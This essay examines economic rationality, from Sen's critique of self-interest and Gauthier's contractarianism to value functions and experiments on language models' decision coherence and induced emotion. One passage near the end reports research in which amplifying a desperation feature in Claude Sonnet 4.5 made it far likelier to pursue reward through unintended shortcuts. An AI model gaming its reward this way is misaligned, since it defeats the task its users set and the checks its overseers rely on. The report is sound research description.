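In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to defining utility in a way that makes everyone an egoist. Revealed preference theory defines a person's utility by what they choose. Sen points out that an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant therefore all count as maximising their own utility, provided each chooses consistently.

Suppose a nurse gives half her wages to a hospice. On this definition she has maximised her own utility, but only in the sense that she chose to give. To learn whether giving made her better off, we would have to ask her or see how she lives. Sen thinks we often have such evidence, and that a choice may be a compromise in which the person's own welfare is only one consideration. He compares economists who look only at choices to whoever set his English literature exam in Calcutta, which added "Whom would you choose?" to a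 question asking candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*.

The definition rules out inconsistency, but Sen doubted that inconsistency is easy to detect in daily life. People like variety, so someone who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday is not being inconsistent, and over longer periods tastes change. He guessed that if economists were polled, some would call the theory unfalsifiable, some falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some patently false. Natarajan (2014), in *Shifting economics*, complains that introductory courses never define economic rationality, and then call whatever the rational agent decides rational.

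A claim that people are selfish can be false only if it concerns what they want. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out three such claims that Sen distinguished:

- Self-centred welfare: how well off I am depends only on my own consumption and the rest of my own life.
- Self-welfare goal: my only goal is to be as well off as possible.
- Self-goal choice: only my own goals guide my choices.

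A father's welfare is not self-centred if he is miserable whenever his daughter is ill. The economist Gary Becker modelled people like him, but Osmani notes that Becker's agents still pursue only their own welfare. In such a model, the father pays for a doctor because his daughter's recovery will make him feel better.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen calls the father's concern sympathy, meaning that another person's welfare affects your own, as when hearing about torture makes you ill. Commitment, in his sense, is choosing something that you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative. You have a commitment if hearing about torture makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say that Sen's whole argument depends on separating these two motives from narrow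 self-interest.

Economists can easily account for sympathy, because a utility function can include other people's happiness, as Edgeworth's did. Peacock (2019) writes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that Sen came to accept that sympathy fits an extended version of the orthodox theory, but thinks this overlooks parts of Sen's original account.

Commitment is harder to explain as self-interest. One could say that people keep their commitments because they enjoy doing so or would feel bad otherwise. Osmani replies, on Sen's behalf, that people often act because they think they ought to, and that the satisfaction they get does not explain how much they sacrifice.

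Committed people aren't necessarily saints. Sen writes at the end of *Rational Fools* that many commitments are to groups between oneself and everyone, such as a class or a community. A striker who gives up a month's pay for the union is committed in this sense, and so is a gang member who goes to prison to protect the gang.

### A deal between strangers

Suppose two strangers who will never deal with each other again agree to swap goods by post. Each can send the goods or cheat by sending an empty box. The table shows what each gains.

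| | The other sends the goods | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You send the goods** | You £3, other £3 | You £0, other £5 |
| **You cheat** | You £5, other £0 | You £1, other £1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other person sends the goods, you get £5 by cheating and £3 by being honest. If the other person cheats, you get £1 by cheating and nothing by being honest. Two egoists therefore both cheat and get £1 each, although they could have had £3 each.

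Enough sympathy can change the outcome. Suppose each person maximises their own money plus λ times the other's. Against an honest partner, honesty is worth 3 + 3λ and cheating is worth 5, so honesty is better only if λ is above ⅔. Most people probably care less than that about a stranger's money.

Commitment works without any such feeling. A woman who believes in keeping agreements sends the goods even though cheating an honest partner would make her £2 richer and no less happy. If both people are like her, they get £3 each. Sen suggested that people can act as if they had preferences other than their own, for instance as if they most wanted both sides to be honest. Peacock explains in *Conclusion* that players who cooperate by following a moral rule do better even by their "true" preferences.

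Two egoists would do better if both became honest, but this does not yet prove that the egoist fails by his own standards. If he became honest while the other person went on cheating, he would get nothing instead of £1.

The honest woman has one ranking of the four outcomes by how much money she gets, and another that puts mutual honesty first. She can also rank these rankings, and think it better to be someone who acts on the second. Sen called this a meta-ranking. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has one too. Economic man, whom Sen called "close to being a social moron", has a single ranking that has to represent his interests, his values and his choices all at once, so he cannot describe any conflict between them.

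Amartya Sen illustrated the problem with pure self-interest through a conversation between two egoists. One asks the way to the railway station. The other points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The first man agrees, intending to open the letter and see if it contains anything valuable. Neither man has miscalculated, but if everyone in their town behaved this way, nobody could trust the directions they were given.

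### In defence of economic man

Economists designed the model to study how economies work, not to describe how people give directions. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, whose 1971 textbook Sen quotes, wanted to know whether an economy driven by self-interest and guided by prices could be orderly, though common sense suggests it would be chaotic. To find out, they had to assume self-interest and see what followed, whether or not people are really selfish.

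Edgeworth had already found part of the answer. In his model, trade in a competitive market leads to an outcome that no person or group could improve on for themselves by trading differently. As the number of traders grows, almost no other outcomes have this property. Sen accepted the result but took little comfort in it, since a person who starts with nothing can end with nothing. He also complained that the question assumed a particular picture of human nature from the start. That seems a fair complaint against someone who uses the model to describe people or advise them, but not against Arrow and Hahn, who said what they were assuming and why.

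A second defence is that most dealings are not between strangers who never meet again. Suppose that after each swap there is a probability δ of another with the same partner, and that each person stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Someone who cheats gains £2 now and loses £2 in every later swap, because each swap will now bring £1 instead of £3. The expected number of later swaps is δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

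δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ ½.

If δ is 0.9, an honest person can expect £30 in total and a cheat only £14. Gossip has much the same effect when partners change, because a cheat's next partner will have heard about him.

So a far-sighted egoist can live honestly among neighbours and seem decent. The argument does not cover deals that nobody will hear about. Even between neighbours, if both know which swap will be their last, neither has a reason to be honest in it, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and so on back to the first. And if everyone expects to be cheated, an egoist has no reason to be the first to behave honestly.

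Economists can also put commitment into the utility function. The philosopher Daniel Hausman recommended this in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005). He thinks economists should use "preference" to mean a ranking that takes into account everything the person cares about, including duties. On this definition, a daughter who turns down a job abroad to nurse her father prefers to stay. Her sense of duty helps determine her preference rather than overriding it. Similarly, the woman who posts the goods is not in a prisoner's dilemma as she ranks the outcomes, since she prefers honesty to an extra £2.

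Sen replies that one can use the word "preference" this way, but economists usually want to infer from people's choices what makes them better off. Once preferences include duties, they can't conclude that the daughter is happier at home than she would have been abroad. The mathematics of utility still works, but utility no longer measures welfare, and economists can no longer claim that people pursue their own interests. Hausman also denies that preference measures welfare, so on this point he and Sen disagree mainly about how to use the word.

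They disagree more seriously about whether people can act on goals that are not their own. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people living in a society can have reason to take account of other people's goals and to follow rules that don't serve their own, even when their own goals are already unselfish. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. The man in the next seat asks him to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but he pulls down the shade.

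Hausman can say that the passenger preferred being considerate to having the sun. The philosopher Philip Pettit has likewise questioned whether anyone can act intentionally without acting on some goal of their own. I think they are right that the passenger has a goal, but *Homo economicus* would still have kept the shade up unless he stood to gain by lowering it.

Widening the utility function can also make a theory too easy to satisfy. In an example of Sen's that Osmani retells, a guest leaves the last apple on the table to avoid seeming greedy, but would have taken one if there had been two. This violates a standard rule of revealed preference, because the guest prefers nothing to an apple in one case and an apple to nothing in the other. We can make the guest consistent by counting "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes, which is sensible here. But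 if we may redescribe the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can ever violate the rule.

### Would an egoist choose to be honest?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a calculating egoist should become the kind of person who keeps agreements. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, says Gauthier's aim in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was to derive morality from rational agents who maximise their own utility and take no interest in the people they deal with. If he succeeded, it would be easy to explain why people should obey moral rules, because self-interest is not a puzzling motive.

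Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever she would gain from it. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement that benefits both sides if she expects the other person to keep it, and otherwise cheats. She gives up £2 every time she is honest with an honest partner. In return, people who can tell what she is like will be honest with her. Gauthier assumes people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their character better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

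In the swap by post, let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and both send the goods. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for honest, while he sees that he can exploit her. In all other cases both people cheat and get £1. The expected gains are then:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
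- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

Recognising a fellow constrained maximiser raises her gain from £1 to £3, and trusting a cheat lowers it from £1 to nothing. A cheat who finds a victim gets £5 instead of £1. The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, she does better than the cheat only if p is more than 2.5 times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, she expects £1.70 and the cheat £1.40. If q rises to 0.4, she expects £1.60 and the cheat £1.80. If only one person in ten is constrained, p has to be more than 6.5 times q. So honest people do better than cheats if there are enough honest people and they are good at recognising one another.

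This calculation leaves out the possibility that one constrained maximiser cheats another by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, includes that possibility and still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. He thinks the argument may work only for a single person joining a population of people who simply follow rules. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing what kind of person to be, r depends on their choices. In a population of egoists, r starts at zero, and the first person to become honest gains nothing and sometimes loses.

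Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does afterwards is not. Similarly, a person may gain by becoming someone who keeps agreements, even though he would gain more by cheating once the other person's goods have arrived. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and Parfit's example is a strong reason to doubt this. In 2013 Gauthier gave up constrained maximisation and argued instead that people who interact should aim for outcomes in which no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Economic man has no such aim, so Gauthier's argument no longer starts from economic man's own goals.

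If Parfit is right, egoism can imply, without being false, that people should stop being egoists. The result is still a problem for a purely self-interested calculator, because he would do best by not being one.

### Anger and guilt as guarantees

The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions do what Gauthier wanted reason to do. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he imagines that Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones would lose $300 in earnings if he went to court to get it back. If Smith knows that Jones only calculates his own interests, he can steal the briefcase safely. If Smith knows that Jones would get furious and sue whatever it costs, he leaves the briefcase alone. Jones then keeps both his briefcase and his earnings, because Smith expects him to act against his own interests if provoked.

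Guilt can do the same for promises. Someone who would give up more than £2 to avoid feeling guilty about cheating will be honest with an honest partner in the postal swap. But this helps her find partners only if they can tell that she is honest. Frank believes they often can, because emotions show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control.

He tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma for money and predicted what the others would do. More than half of the players whom others expected to cheat did cheat, about twice the rate for players in general. But the players could make promises to each other, so they may have based their predictions partly on what people said and how readily they said it.

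The usual objection is that if looking honest is valuable, cheats will learn to do it. Frank replies that faking is difficult and that people look more carefully when cheats become common. But people are not very good at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of over 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If p were 0.54 and q 0.46, the ratio would be about 1.2. With the payoffs above, cheats do better unless the ratio is more than 2, however many honest people there are. Most of those studies used brief recordings of strangers, though, and people may judge better when they have known someone for years or can ask around.

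Emotions can also work against a person's interests. Jones's anger protects him only if Smith knows about it and can control himself. Someone who sues over every slight will spend a lot of time in court, and the vmPFC patients who rejected unfair offers deterred no one, because they would not play the same proposer again. A healthy person needs to get angry about the right things, and Frank's argument does not explain how people do this.

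### What people do in fifteen societies

An egoist's prospects depend on the people around him, who differ a good deal from place to place. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game and similar games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that the selfish model did not fit behaviour in any of them.

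The average offer in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga were close to economic man in that they almost never rejected an offer, however small. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift in those societies puts the recipient under an obligation.

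Groups that traded more in markets tended to make more equal offers, and so did groups that gained more from working with people outside the family. This should surprise anyone who thinks markets make people behave like economic man. In 2010 Henrich and another team reported similar results from a new set of fifteen populations. People offered strangers more where they bought more of their food, and also if they belonged to a world religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfairness.

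Generous offers alone don't show that people are unselfish, since an egoist who expects others to reject small offers will make large ones. But in several of the societies in the 2001 report, people offered more than the amount that would have earned them the most. A defender of Homo economicus can also say that players brought habits from repeated dealings into a game they played once. The Orma of Kenya, for instance, compared a game about contributing to a common pot with *harambee*, their collections for projects such as village schools. This is plausible, but someone who follows a habit when it costs money and nobody will find out is not calculating his own advantage.

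A clever egoist might still do well in these games. He could learn which offers people in each society reject, offer just enough to avoid rejection, and accept whatever anyone offered him. The games show that few people are like economic man, but they don't show that he would do badly.

*Generosity Pays* (Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) reports that unselfish people in American and European surveys tended to have higher incomes and more children than selfish people. Some of the surveys followed the same people over time, which makes it less likely that people were generous simply because they had money. But a person can be selfish without being good at calculating, so the average for selfish people may be a poor guide to how a selfish person who plans carefully would do.

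### Psychopaths

Psychopaths may be the nearest real people to *Homo economicus*, since they reason well but care very little about others. Wonderly reports in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they typically score at or above average on intelligence tests and that many manipulate other people skilfully. They know what others regard as right and wrong, and can use that knowledge to seem generous or honest. A few gain wealth and power.

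Many of them nevertheless manage their own interests badly. In a case that Wonderly takes from the psychologist Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but realized he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. He had found a means to his end, but he risked years in prison to save himself a walk. No one who weighed the risks against the benefits as economic man does would have done it.

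The philosopher Jeanette Kennett concludes that psychopaths are instrumentally rational in the short term at best. A psychopath might plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to be a doctor, with no skills for either career and no plan to acquire them. Heidi Maibom, another philosopher, adds that psychopaths overestimate their abilities and are slow to change course when things go badly. She thinks these weaknesses make it harder for them to will the means to their ends. If she and Kennett are right, psychopaths resemble Elliot more than they resemble economic man, although Elliot was not cruel.

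Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti disagree. After reviewing experiments in which psychopaths had to learn which actions brought rewards, they argued that psychopaths are insensitive to certain kinds of information and so may be unaware of the means to their ends, though they can still take the means they know about. This may explain some failures in the laboratory, but it explains the robbery poorly, since the man presumably knew that people go to prison for robbery.

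Some philosophers think that the ability to care about others and the ability to look after oneself have a common source. If so, people who lack the first may also lack the second. Kennett points out that children begin to control themselves and reflect on their desires at around the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. But Wonderly observes that psychopaths' moral failings seem far more severe than their general failings of reason, which would be odd if morality and reason depended on a single ability.

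The way psychologists diagnose psychopathy also makes the inference unsafe. The usual checklist has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis. The items include callousness and manipulation, but also impulsiveness, delinquency and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so imprudence counts toward the diagnosis. A selfish man who planned carefully, controlled his temper and stayed out of trouble would score low on the last three, and researchers using the checklist could easily miss him.

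## What do formal models of optimising agents leave out?

The utility function of *Homo economicus* only ranks outcomes. To act on the ranking, as a healthy agent does, he also has to find out what his options are, estimate what each is worth, know when to stop deliberating and finish what he starts. Economists can take these abilities for granted when they study only what people choose, but anyone who builds an artificial agent has to supply them. Some AI researchers have looked to patients like Elliot for clues about how to do it.

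### Describing choices and making them

Suppose Elena always eats at whichever open restaurant comes first in the alphabet. She can rank any two restaurants and never reverses her ranking, so a utility function fits her choices. Aroma gets 100, Bella gets 99, and so on down to Zorba's. Elena has never considered the food, but someone who had tried every restaurant in town, and whose preferences happened to follow alphabetical order, would have the same utility function.

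The function describes Elena's choices but not how she makes them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that many utility functions can fit the same set of consistent purchases.

Andrews proposes using coherence tests to check and train AI systems. These tests are attractive because they check only whether a system's answers fit together, so nobody needs to know the right answers. But Andrews warns that coherence "is not sufficient for good behavior", because a system's beliefs and goals could be consistent and still terrible.

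A utility function also doesn't help an agent find the best option. Someone with ten errands can do them in 3,628,800 different orders. With twenty errands, a computer checking a billion orders a second would take about 77 years to check them all. There are much faster ways to find a good order, but the utility function doesn't provide them.

### When to stop looking for a restaurant

Elliot's evenings driving between restaurants resemble what mathematicians call a stopping problem. Suppose a restaurant's worth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each visit costs 0.02 in time and petrol, and the diner can always go back to the best place so far. If that place is worth z, another visit helps only if the next restaurant is worth more. The average gain from one more visit is

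∫ (x − z) dx, for x from z to 1, which equals (1 − z)²/2.

The diner should keep looking while this gain is larger than the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so 1 − z = 0.2 and z = 0.8.

The best rule is therefore to accept anything worth more than 0.8. One restaurant in five is that good, so the search takes five visits on average. The diner ends up with a meal worth 0.9 on average and has spent 0.1 finding it. Other standards do worse:

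| Accept anything above | Average visits | Average worth of the meal | Left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first place) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A diner who ignores the cost of searching should keep looking as long as a better restaurant might exist. Then z is 1, so no restaurant is good enough and the search never ends, even though the diner's ranking of restaurants is coherent.

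A diner who notices the cost but feels only a hundredth of it does little better. This diner holds out for a meal worth at least 0.98, which takes 50 visits on average. The meal is worth 0.99 on average, but the search really costs 1, so the diner would have done slightly better to stay at home.

Indifference between restaurants would therefore not be enough to explain Elliot's long search. We also have to suppose that he hardly minded the time it took, or that he believed some restaurants were better but could not tell which. The first possibility fits his lack of distress about other losses, but nobody measured how much he valued his time.

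### Deciding how long to decide

To use this rule, the diner has to know how good the local restaurants tend to be and what a visit costs, and then do some algebra. Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organisations and helped found artificial intelligence, doubted that people could meet such demands in real life. He thought the mind's capacity for solving complex problems was "very small compared with the size of the problems" (quoted in Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*).

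Simon called rationality within these limits "bounded rationality". He argued that people often "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough and lower their standards if they find none.

Satisficing works well in the restaurant example. A diner who settles for 0.6, or holds out for 0.9, still gets most of the benefit of the perfect rule. But a standard of 0.99 works very badly unless the diner lowers it as the evening goes on. So a satisficer can do without exact calculation but needs a rough sense of what is good enough, and Elliot may have lacked that sense.

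Calculating the perfect rule may not even be worthwhile. Suppose the algebra takes as much time as two and a half visits, and so takes 0.05 off the result. A diner who guesses a standard of 0.7 ends up with about 0.78, while one who works out the right standard ends up with 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.75, so guessing is better. But the diner would have to compare the two figures to find that out, which also takes time, and might first want to know whether the comparison was worth making. An agent that had to justify every step by a calculation could never start, because each calculation would first need another to justify it.

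An economist can account for the time and effort of thinking in the utility function. This describes the agent's situation more accurately, but it gives the agent a harder problem to solve.

Something other than further calculation has to end the regress, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or hunger. Another solution is the filter that Bratman and his colleagues designed, which discards options that conflict with existing plans. Damasio's somatic markers could do the same, since they are supposed to shorten the list of options before a person starts to analyse it. The regress shows that an agent needs some such device, but not that the device has to be an emotion.

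### Estimating how things will turn out

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, have a precise way to describe a device of this kind. A value function V estimates how well things will turn out from the present state, before the final result is known. The correct values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

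Here s is the present state, a is an action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent picks the action a that makes the bracket largest. The value of a state is therefore the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the next state.

The diner's state is z, the worth of the best restaurant found so far. Stopping gives a reward of z, while continuing to search subtracts 0.02 and leads to a new state. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the value of being in state z, V(z), is the larger of z and 0.8.

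We can check this for a diner who has seen only bad restaurants. Four times in five, the next place is also below 0.8, so the diner's prospects remain at 0.8. One time in five it is better, with an average worth of 0.9. The value of going on is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.8. A diner who knows this figure only has to compare it with the worth of the restaurant across the street, and doesn't have to imagine the rest of the evening.

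A utility function scores the dinner after the diner has eaten it, whereas the value function scores the diner's position on the way there. Two agents with the same utility function can therefore behave very differently if one of them estimates value poorly. The Bellman equation defines the correct estimates, but an agent that doesn't know how its actions affect the world has to learn from experience, and its estimates can be wrong or out of date.

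### Sutskever's argument from a patient

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution has hardcoded. He was discussing what current AI systems lack with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of emotions in making us "a viable agent".

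He also explained why an AI system might benefit from a value function. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, which then gets a score. The training process uses that score to adjust every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. Similarly, if a value function detected after a thousand steps that an approach to a programming problem wouldn't work, the model could learn immediately not to start that way again.

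Sutskever thinks emotions serve us well partly because they are simple, which makes them useful in a wide range of situations. He acknowledges that they can also mislead us, and gives the example of hunger (if that counts as an emotion), which guides people badly where food is plentiful. He is unsure whether an AI model would need anything like emotions built in, since it might learn something equivalent from the huge quantity of text it is trained on.

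Most importantly, he conceded that anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, "just more slowly". He thought models generalise far worse than people do, and regarded this as a more fundamental problem.

How much the concession matters depends on how much slower the alternative is. An agent with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 sequences to consider. If it has good estimates of value, it can look only two steps ahead, compare nine sequences and choose the one that leads to the most promising position. A fast computer can easily check 59,049 sequences, but each extra step triples the number. An agent that reaches the same answer too late has still done worse, as the restaurant search shows.

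Sutskever did not name the patient. If he was thinking of Elliot, several details do not match. Elliot's damage came from a tumour, not a stroke or an accident. The best-known story about his indecision concerns restaurants. Damasio described him as showing very little emotion, rather than none. Elliot could also still make some decisions, since he chose to put his savings into a partnership and to marry again.

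A more serious problem for the argument is that Elliot's brain damage extended well beyond the vmPFC, so his case can't show that the loss of emotion alone impaired his decisions.

The patients do have something like a faulty value function, though, since they are slow to revise what they have learned when rewards change. They look more like agents with outdated value estimates than agents with no value function. Outdated estimates would also explain quick bad decisions, which a missing value function would not explain if its only effect were to slow a person down. However, Sutskever's "more slowly" was about how fast an AI system learns, so he was not predicting how long a patient would take to decide.

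### Language models in the Iowa game

If people need signals from the body to win the Iowa Gambling Task, we might expect a language model, which has no body, to lose. Li and colleagues tested five models that were current in 2024 and early 2025 and compared them with 120 people. They changed the wording and payoffs so that the models could not rely on descriptions of the game in their training data.

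All five language models did better than the people, and four came close to the performance of two well-established strategies for such games. Li and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found that the language models relied more than the people did on the accumulated record of wins and losses. The language models also stuck more consistently to the deck with the best record.

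An agent can therefore do well on the Iowa task without somatic markers in Damasio's sense. This supports Maia and McClelland's argument that knowledge of the decks could be enough, but it is not evidence that people play as the models do. A good score is also weak evidence of good practical judgement, since MJ, the patient who needed half an hour to choose from a menu, performed normally on the task too.

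In another of Li and colleagues' tests, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed which colour hid a coin and bet some of their points on the guess. People bet little when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. The models varied their bets much less, and two of them bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds.

Those two were not necessarily choosing badly. If a win adds as many points as a loss takes away, an agent that cares only about its average number of points should stake as much as it can whenever the odds favour it. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its points should stake 20 per cent of them when the odds are six to four in its favour, and 80 per cent when they are nine to one. Both agents are consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which is the better gambler.

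### Do language models choose coherently?

Researchers have also given language models economists' tests of coherence. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at changing exchange rates. They scored the choices with Afriat's measure of wasted money, on which the best score is 1.

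GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1. In comparable studies, groups of people averaged between 0.86 and 0.98. The two smaller models scored between 0.953 and 0.994, and became less consistent when they had to pick from a list of options instead of naming an amount.

Newer studies have found weaknesses that this kind of test can miss. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model that reasons well "need not be a coherent chooser", because reasoning can't settle a choice between conflicting ends. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had almost perfectly transitive preferences and rejected investments that were plainly worse.

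But a model could favour an investment more or less strongly depending on its place in the list, or on whether the list included a third investment that nobody should want. These effects seldom reversed a choice unless the model was nearly indifferent. Noonan and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to irrelevant options in vmPFC patients, but the resemblance is superficial, because a model can be sensitive to list order for reasons unrelated to brain damage or emotion.

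Language models are less consistent about moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports tests of five models on 12 sets of moral choices each, which varied in severity and order. No model was consistent in all 12. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model applied the ranking decisively in only eight, making the same choice at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten sets that fitted a ranking.

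In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that answered at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

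Elliot could reason at length about a choice and then be unable to make it, whereas in these results language models tend to make more consistent choices when they reason more. But the researchers supplied the options and asked for an answer, so a model had no opportunity to keep searching for better ones.

### Adding emotion to a language model

A few researchers have tried to test Damasio's idea directly by giving language models something like emotion. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and Glover identified 310 patterns in these numbers that appeared with emotional text but not with neutral text. He recorded the pattern that an experience produced in the model and later added part of it back, as what he called an echo, while the model made a related decision.

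The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had been safe. It made 40 choices in each of four conditions:

| What the model received | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The echo only | 22% |
| A written description of what had happened | 52% |
| The description and the echo | 80% |

The echo made almost no difference on its own, but adding it to the description raised the model's good choices from 52 to 80 per cent. Glover compares the model that had only the description to a vmPFC patient, who knows which option is bad but doesn't act on it, and the model that had both to a healthy person.

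This is a weak analogue of a brain injury, because Glover removed nothing from the model. An intact model given a description stands in for the patient, and the same model with an extra signal stands in for the healthy person. To imitate a lesion, a researcher would have to suppress the model's own emotional patterns and see whether its decisions got worse while its knowledge stayed the same.

The task also differs from the Iowa game. The model did not learn about the paths by trying them repeatedly, and much of its difficulty came from a strong preference for blue and for whichever path came first. When the blue path came first and the model had only the description, it made good choices just 10 per cent of the time. The echo may have helped mainly by disrupting these preferences. The comparison can't rule this out because none of the four conditions included an unemotional signal of the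 same strength.

Glover also had to make the echo four times as strong as in an earlier experiment before it affected choices. At that strength, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. He thinks a larger model might need a weaker echo.

Stronger emotional signals can also make a model behave worse. Glover describes research in which Anthropic identified 171 emotion features in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers amplified the feature for desperation, the model became 14 times as likely to seek its reward through unintended shortcuts. The emotion features evidently influenced the model's behaviour, but they did not direct it towards what its users wanted.

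Other experiments have found smaller or less predictable effects. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four small models imagine an emotional scene and then play the full Iowa game. The models learned to prefer the good decks, and on average the induced emotion made no significant difference.

Anger mattered only in some combinations of model and set-up. It slowed GPT-oss-20b's recovery from a bad start. In a simpler set-up, anger made the same model take longer to settle on a single deck, but made Qwen2.5-7B settle about 11 rounds earlier. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that adding emotional signals changed how small models played strategic games, often in unstable ways that did not match how people react. When Tak and colleagues induced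 emotions in a model, its choices became slightly less coherent.

Language models can also describe feelings that have little to do with their choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums and then had them choose between gambles. Most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when they rated each outcome separately, but this difference largely disappeared when they made choices. Their ratings also did not reliably predict their choices any better than the sums themselves did. Asking a language model about its feelings is therefore not a good way to find its value function, if it has something like one.

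None of these experiments gives much support to the idea that a machine needs emotion to choose well. They don't refute Sutskever either, because he was speculating about a signal that guides an agent through a long task, and a single emotional nudge before a card game is a poor substitute for such a signal.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Research is a better test, because a researcher must constantly judge whether an approach is promising long before seeing the final result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The expert or the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI assistant wrote and ran the code for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

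Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time AI models and human experts needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. So a model without an evolved brain can choose experiments better than experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. This is close to what a value function does. The best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess that repeated the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. Some of the models' skill at choosing experiments may therefore come from estimates of value that they learned in training, as Sutskever had thought possible.

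The study left out part of what Elliot found hard. The researchers chose the problems, supplied a score showing how each attempt was going, and fixed the amount of computing time. On four of the problems, they also hid how they calculated the score, and Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few problems, this drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the comparison was also unfair to the model.

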